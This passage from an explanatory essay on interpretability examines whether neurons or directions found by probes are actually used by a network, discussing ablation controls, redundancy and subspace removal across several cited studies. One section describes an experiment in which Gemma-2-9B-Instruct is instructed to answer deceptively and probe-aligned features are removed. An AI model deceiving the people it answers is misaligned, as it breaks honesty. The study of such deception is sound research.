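In the running example, a probe on units 1 and 2, where unit 2 is the suppressor, recovers s exactly. A probe on units 1 and 3, the only units that contain s, has an R² of 0.2. The decoding test therefore ranks the list with the suppressor higher. This ranking is correct for choosing the units a decoder needs, but not for identifying the units that contain s.

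This may partly explain a pattern in an older comparison. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared six ranking methods. It scored each method by how well parts of speech can be decoded from the BERT neurons it selects, and by how closely it agrees with a combined ranking from the other methods. The table gives the five rows that have both scores. The accuracies are for 30 neurons, and guessing would give 50%.

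| Ranking | Decoding accuracy | Agreement with other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weights, L2 penalty (ridge) | 95% | 0.36 |
| Probe weights, L1 penalty | 93% | 0.47 |
| Difference between class means (Probeless) | 92% | 0.53 |
| Overlap between high activations and the label | 91% | 0.37 |
| Random | 81% | 0.02 |

The ridge ranking decodes best but agrees with the others much less than Probeless does, and its neurons overlap with those of any other method by at most 29%. Fan and colleagues suggest that it selects groups of correlated, redundant neurons. Suppressors would also help a ridge probe and would not appear in a ranking by class means, but the study does not test for them. The task is easy, since accuracy reached 92% with 100 random neurons.

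Agreement between methods is weak evidence of their quality. Fan and colleagues recommend it as a measure, and Probeless scored highest on it in most of the layers and models they tested. But three of the six methods use the weights of the same linear classifier with different penalties, so their agreement partly reflects this similarity. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods can raise one another's scores, and that a method that finds a new set of relevant neurons would score badly. All six methods also rely on statistical association with the label, so even perfect agreement would not show what the network uses.

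### Removing the units

Ablation can test whether the listed units matter. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* made each list from half of the sentence pairs and tested on the other half whether the model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Zeroing the listed 1% of units lowered accuracy by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for a random 1%. Setting the listed units to their mean values also lowered accuracy more than random ablation did.

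The drop in accuracy varied widely between models. It was 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral but only 0.76 in DeepSeek, which is less than the average drop for random units. The mean drop in the five models other than Gemma and Mistral was 3.9 points. The procedure can therefore find units that matter in one model and nearly irrelevant ones in another, so a test on one model doesn't validate it for others.

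The H-neurons have a weaker causal effect. Zeroing nine of them in Gemma lowered its accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, while zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, more than half as much. Cavus and colleagues call the H-neurons' effect significant and say that random neurons don't reproduce it, but their significance test compares the model without the H-neurons to the intact model, not to the model without the random neurons.

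The direction of the effect is also odd, since removing neurons that cause hallucinations should make answers more accurate. This may be because the list includes neurons with negative weights, which are more active when the model answers correctly. Doubling the neurons' activity lowered accuracy slightly too. The neurons seem to matter a little for answering questions, but the experiment does not show that they produce hallucinations.

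A fair comparison needs many random sets of units that resemble the listed ones. Wilam used 200 sets for each of 16 Python elements and measured the loss at positions where the grammar fixes the next token. In the fully trained network, removing the listed neurons raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than removing random ones did, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about a third. For "try" the difference was 5.95 nats, which lowers that probability by a factor of almost 400. Removing the listed neurons raised the loss more than the random average for 14 of the 16 elements. Some random sets also raised the loss a lot, so a comparison with only one or two sets could easily mislead.

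Random units should match the listed ones in number, layer and average activity. If a unit's activation has mean 10 and standard deviation 1, zeroing it causes a mean squared change of 101, whereas fixing it at its mean causes a mean squared change of 1. Most of the damage from zeroing such a unit may come from removing its mean activation, which has nothing to do with any property.

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) studied four image recognition networks, including AlexNet and ResNet101. For each layer and image class, they sorted the units into 16 equal groups by selectivity (how much more a unit responds to the class than to other images) and by average activity. They trained a probe on each group, then zeroed the group and recorded how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

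Probes worked best on highly selective units, including those that respond less to the class than to other images. Yet removing most of these units did little damage. The groups that mattered most were both selective and highly active. In one layer of AlexNet, removing such a group lowered the rank of the correct label for bookcase images by nearly 300 places. Hayne and colleagues conclude that the units found by decoding only partly overlap with those the network needs. Some of this pattern probably comes from the method, since zeroing a nearly inactive unit changes almost nothing. Fixing each unit at its mean activation would test selectivity more fairly.

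Removing the listed units should harm the network's performance on the property more than its unrelated abilities. This comparison is needed because removing important units can harm everything the network does. Cavus and colleagues did not make this comparison and call it the most important next step.

### Why a high R² does not show use

Suppose the next layer computes y = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v_d x_d. Fixing unit j at its mean changes y by an amount whose variance is vⱼ²σⱼ², where σⱼ² is the unit's variance. The part of this change that goes with the probe subspace has variance

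vⱼ²σⱼ²R²ⱼ.

The encoding model provides R²ⱼ but no information about vⱼ, the network's own outgoing weight for the unit. With σⱼ = 1, a unit with an R² of 0.9 and an outgoing weight of 0.1 contributes 0.009, while a unit with an R² of 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 1 contributes 0.1.

Wilam's results show that a network can come to depend much more on the listed neurons during training while probe accuracy barely changes. At the first saved checkpoint, after about 4 billion tokens, linear probes already distinguished the real Python elements from the control prompts with a median accuracy of 99.8%, which left almost no room for improvement. Removing the neurons listed at that stage raised the loss by only 0.06 nats more than removing random ones. After 2 trillion tokens, the probes' accuracy was 99.9% and the effect of removal was 0.40 nats. The two tests did not cover the same elements, so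 they are only roughly comparable.

Redundancy can cause the opposite error. Suppose ten units each equal 1 when a property is present and 0 otherwise, and the next layer responds if their sum exceeds 4.5. Removing any five or fewer units doesn't stop the response, but removing six does. Testing the units one at a time would therefore show no effect for any of them, even though the network uses all ten. It is better to remove progressively larger groups, and to include the correlated units that the list left out.

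Antverg and Belinkov saw an extreme version of this in BERT. In most of their tests, they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 without changing the output. When they removed 80% to 90% of the neurons, the model mostly produced punctuation, so they could learn little about any grammatical attribute from its output.

They had more success shifting the neurons than removing them. To change the gender of a Spanish word, for instance, they moved the listed neurons from the average for one gender towards the average for the other, with larger steps for higher-ranked neurons. They then counted how often the model produced the right word with the wrong value of the attribute, such as "made" instead of "makes" for tense. Shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons in layer 2 caused this error for 37% of words and an error of some kind for 49%. Zeroing the same neurons gave 0% and 1%.

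The gap between 37% and 49% measures damage to things other than the attribute. Across nine combinations of attribute and layer, the Probeless ranking gave the highest rate of targeted errors in five, and it always needed the fewest neurons or tied for the fewest. The Gaussian ranking, which had worked well for decoding with few neurons, usually did worst. These results are the study's main evidence for separating encoded from used information.

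The test favours Probeless, however. Each shift is proportional to the difference between a neuron's class means, and Probeless picks the neurons with the largest differences, so the test shifts its neurons the most. The shifts were also up to eight times that difference, which may push neurons well outside their usual range. The result shows that the model responds to these neurons, but not how much it relies on them in ordinary text.

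### What a probe reads and what drives the output

Tiwari and colleagues directly compared the features that align with a probe with the features that affect the model's output. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when labeling factual statements true or false. Their main probe was a fixed truth direction from earlier work, which does not depend on a penalty. They ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each feature's direction aligns with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" is to small changes in the feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

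They then removed sets of 16 features, counted how many answers changed, and measured how far the probe's output moved relative to its usual size.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Shift in probe output |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by alignment and activity together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
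| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's output three times as much as removing the shared features did, but changed only half as many answers. It also removed more than twice as much of the activation, so the size of the disturbance does not explain why removing the shared features changed more answers.

With 54 features, the shared set changed 27% of answers, compared with 6% for an equally large set that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. In that comparison, the features were ranked and tested on the same statements. When the researchers ranked them on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the figures were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%. The order stayed the same, but the gap between shared and probe-only features fell from about 21 percentage points to 3.7.

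The first row of the table suggests that the problem with the alignment ranking was that it ignored how active each feature is. Alignment depends only on the weights, so a feature that is almost always inactive can rank high. Taking activity into account nearly tripled the number of changed answers, without using any information about the model's own sensitivity. A probe's weights can therefore help to find causally relevant features when combined with the activations.

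Nearly all the changed answers went from "True" to "False" (86 out of 90 in one test), and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Removing the features thus biased the answers towards "False" and did not make the model more honest. The model still always answered either "True" or "False", but this is a narrow check on its other abilities.

The study covers one model, one layer and one task. Removing the whole truth direction changed 18.1% of answers, more than removing any set of 16 features in the table, so single units or features may not be the right thing to remove.

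### Removing a subspace instead of units

In the earlier example of memory and movement, two units carry two properties along perpendicular directions, with x₁ = a + b and x₂ = a − b, where a and b are independent and have equal variance. The next layer recovers a as (x₁ + x₂)/2 and b as (x₁ − x₂)/2. Zeroing unit 1 changes these estimates to (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2, which are equally inaccurate, and zeroing unit 2 adds the same amount of error to both. Removing the direction (1, 1) instead changes the activations to (b, −b), from which the next layer can still recover b exactly but can recover nothing about a.

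The network processes a and b separately, but no list of units could reveal this. Neuroscientists call the ideal result a double dissociation: one lesion impairs the first ability and spares the second, and another lesion does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, measure it with the index

max(0, smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop),

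where each drop is a loss of accuracy. Suppose removing subspace A costs 0.6 on task A and 0.1 on task B, while removing subspace B costs 0.5 on task B and 0.2 on task A. The index is then 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. In the two-unit example, it is 0 for units and 1 for directions if losing a property reduces accuracy on its task from 1 to 0.

Saha and colleagues trained two recurrent networks with 256 units each, one using the softplus activation function and the other tanh, on 11 simple cognitive tasks. They then tried to separate two tasks that need different computations: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. They learned the separation at several levels of freedom and tested it by removing each part while the network ran.

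| What they removed | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units, ranked by each task's share of their variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Perpendicular subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces at any angle, within limits | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, removing units harmed the wrong task at least as much as the right one, but removing subspaces gave a clear double dissociation. An algorithm trained to find a better division of the units raised the index only to 0.08, so a poor ranking was not the main problem. Variance shares do work as a guide in the softplus network, where 74% of the units responded mainly to one task, compared with 30% in the tanh network.

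Small differences in the table mean little. In the softplus network, subspaces at any angle score slightly lower than perpendicular ones, even though their best possible separation cannot be worse, because they include the perpendicular ones. Searching over subspaces also offers far more freedom than choosing units, so tests on held-out trials matter.

The evidence for language models is less direct. Saha and colleagues looked for separate subspaces for syntax and meaning, and tested whether a sentence's nearest neighbours in the syntax subspace had the same grammatical structure. The syntax subspace's relative advantage over the meaning subspace on this test was 0.33 when each consisted of whole units, 0.85 when the two were perpendicular and 0.94 when they could be at any angle. The information is therefore separable, but they did not remove these subspaces to test whether the model uses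 them separately.

A probe subspace is easy to remove. If the columns of Q are an orthonormal basis of the subspace and μ is the mean activation, one replaces each activation vector h with

h − QQᵀ(h − μ).

As with units, the controls are random subspaces of equal dimension that remove about as much variance, and a check on unrelated abilities. The subspace must also be one the network could plausibly use, unlike the OLS directions for birth years and belief states.

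Redundancy can also hide the effect of removing a subspace. In the running example, the probe for s has weights (1, −1, 0). Removing this direction turns units 1 and 2 into s/2 + d, but unit 3 still equals s + d. Subtracting unit 1 from unit 3 leaves s/2, so a new probe can recover s perfectly. If the network's output did not change, the network may have been using unit 3. An unchanged output is therefore evidence that the network does not use a property only if a newly trained probe can no longer decode that property. If it still can, one can remove the new probe's direction as well and repeat the test.
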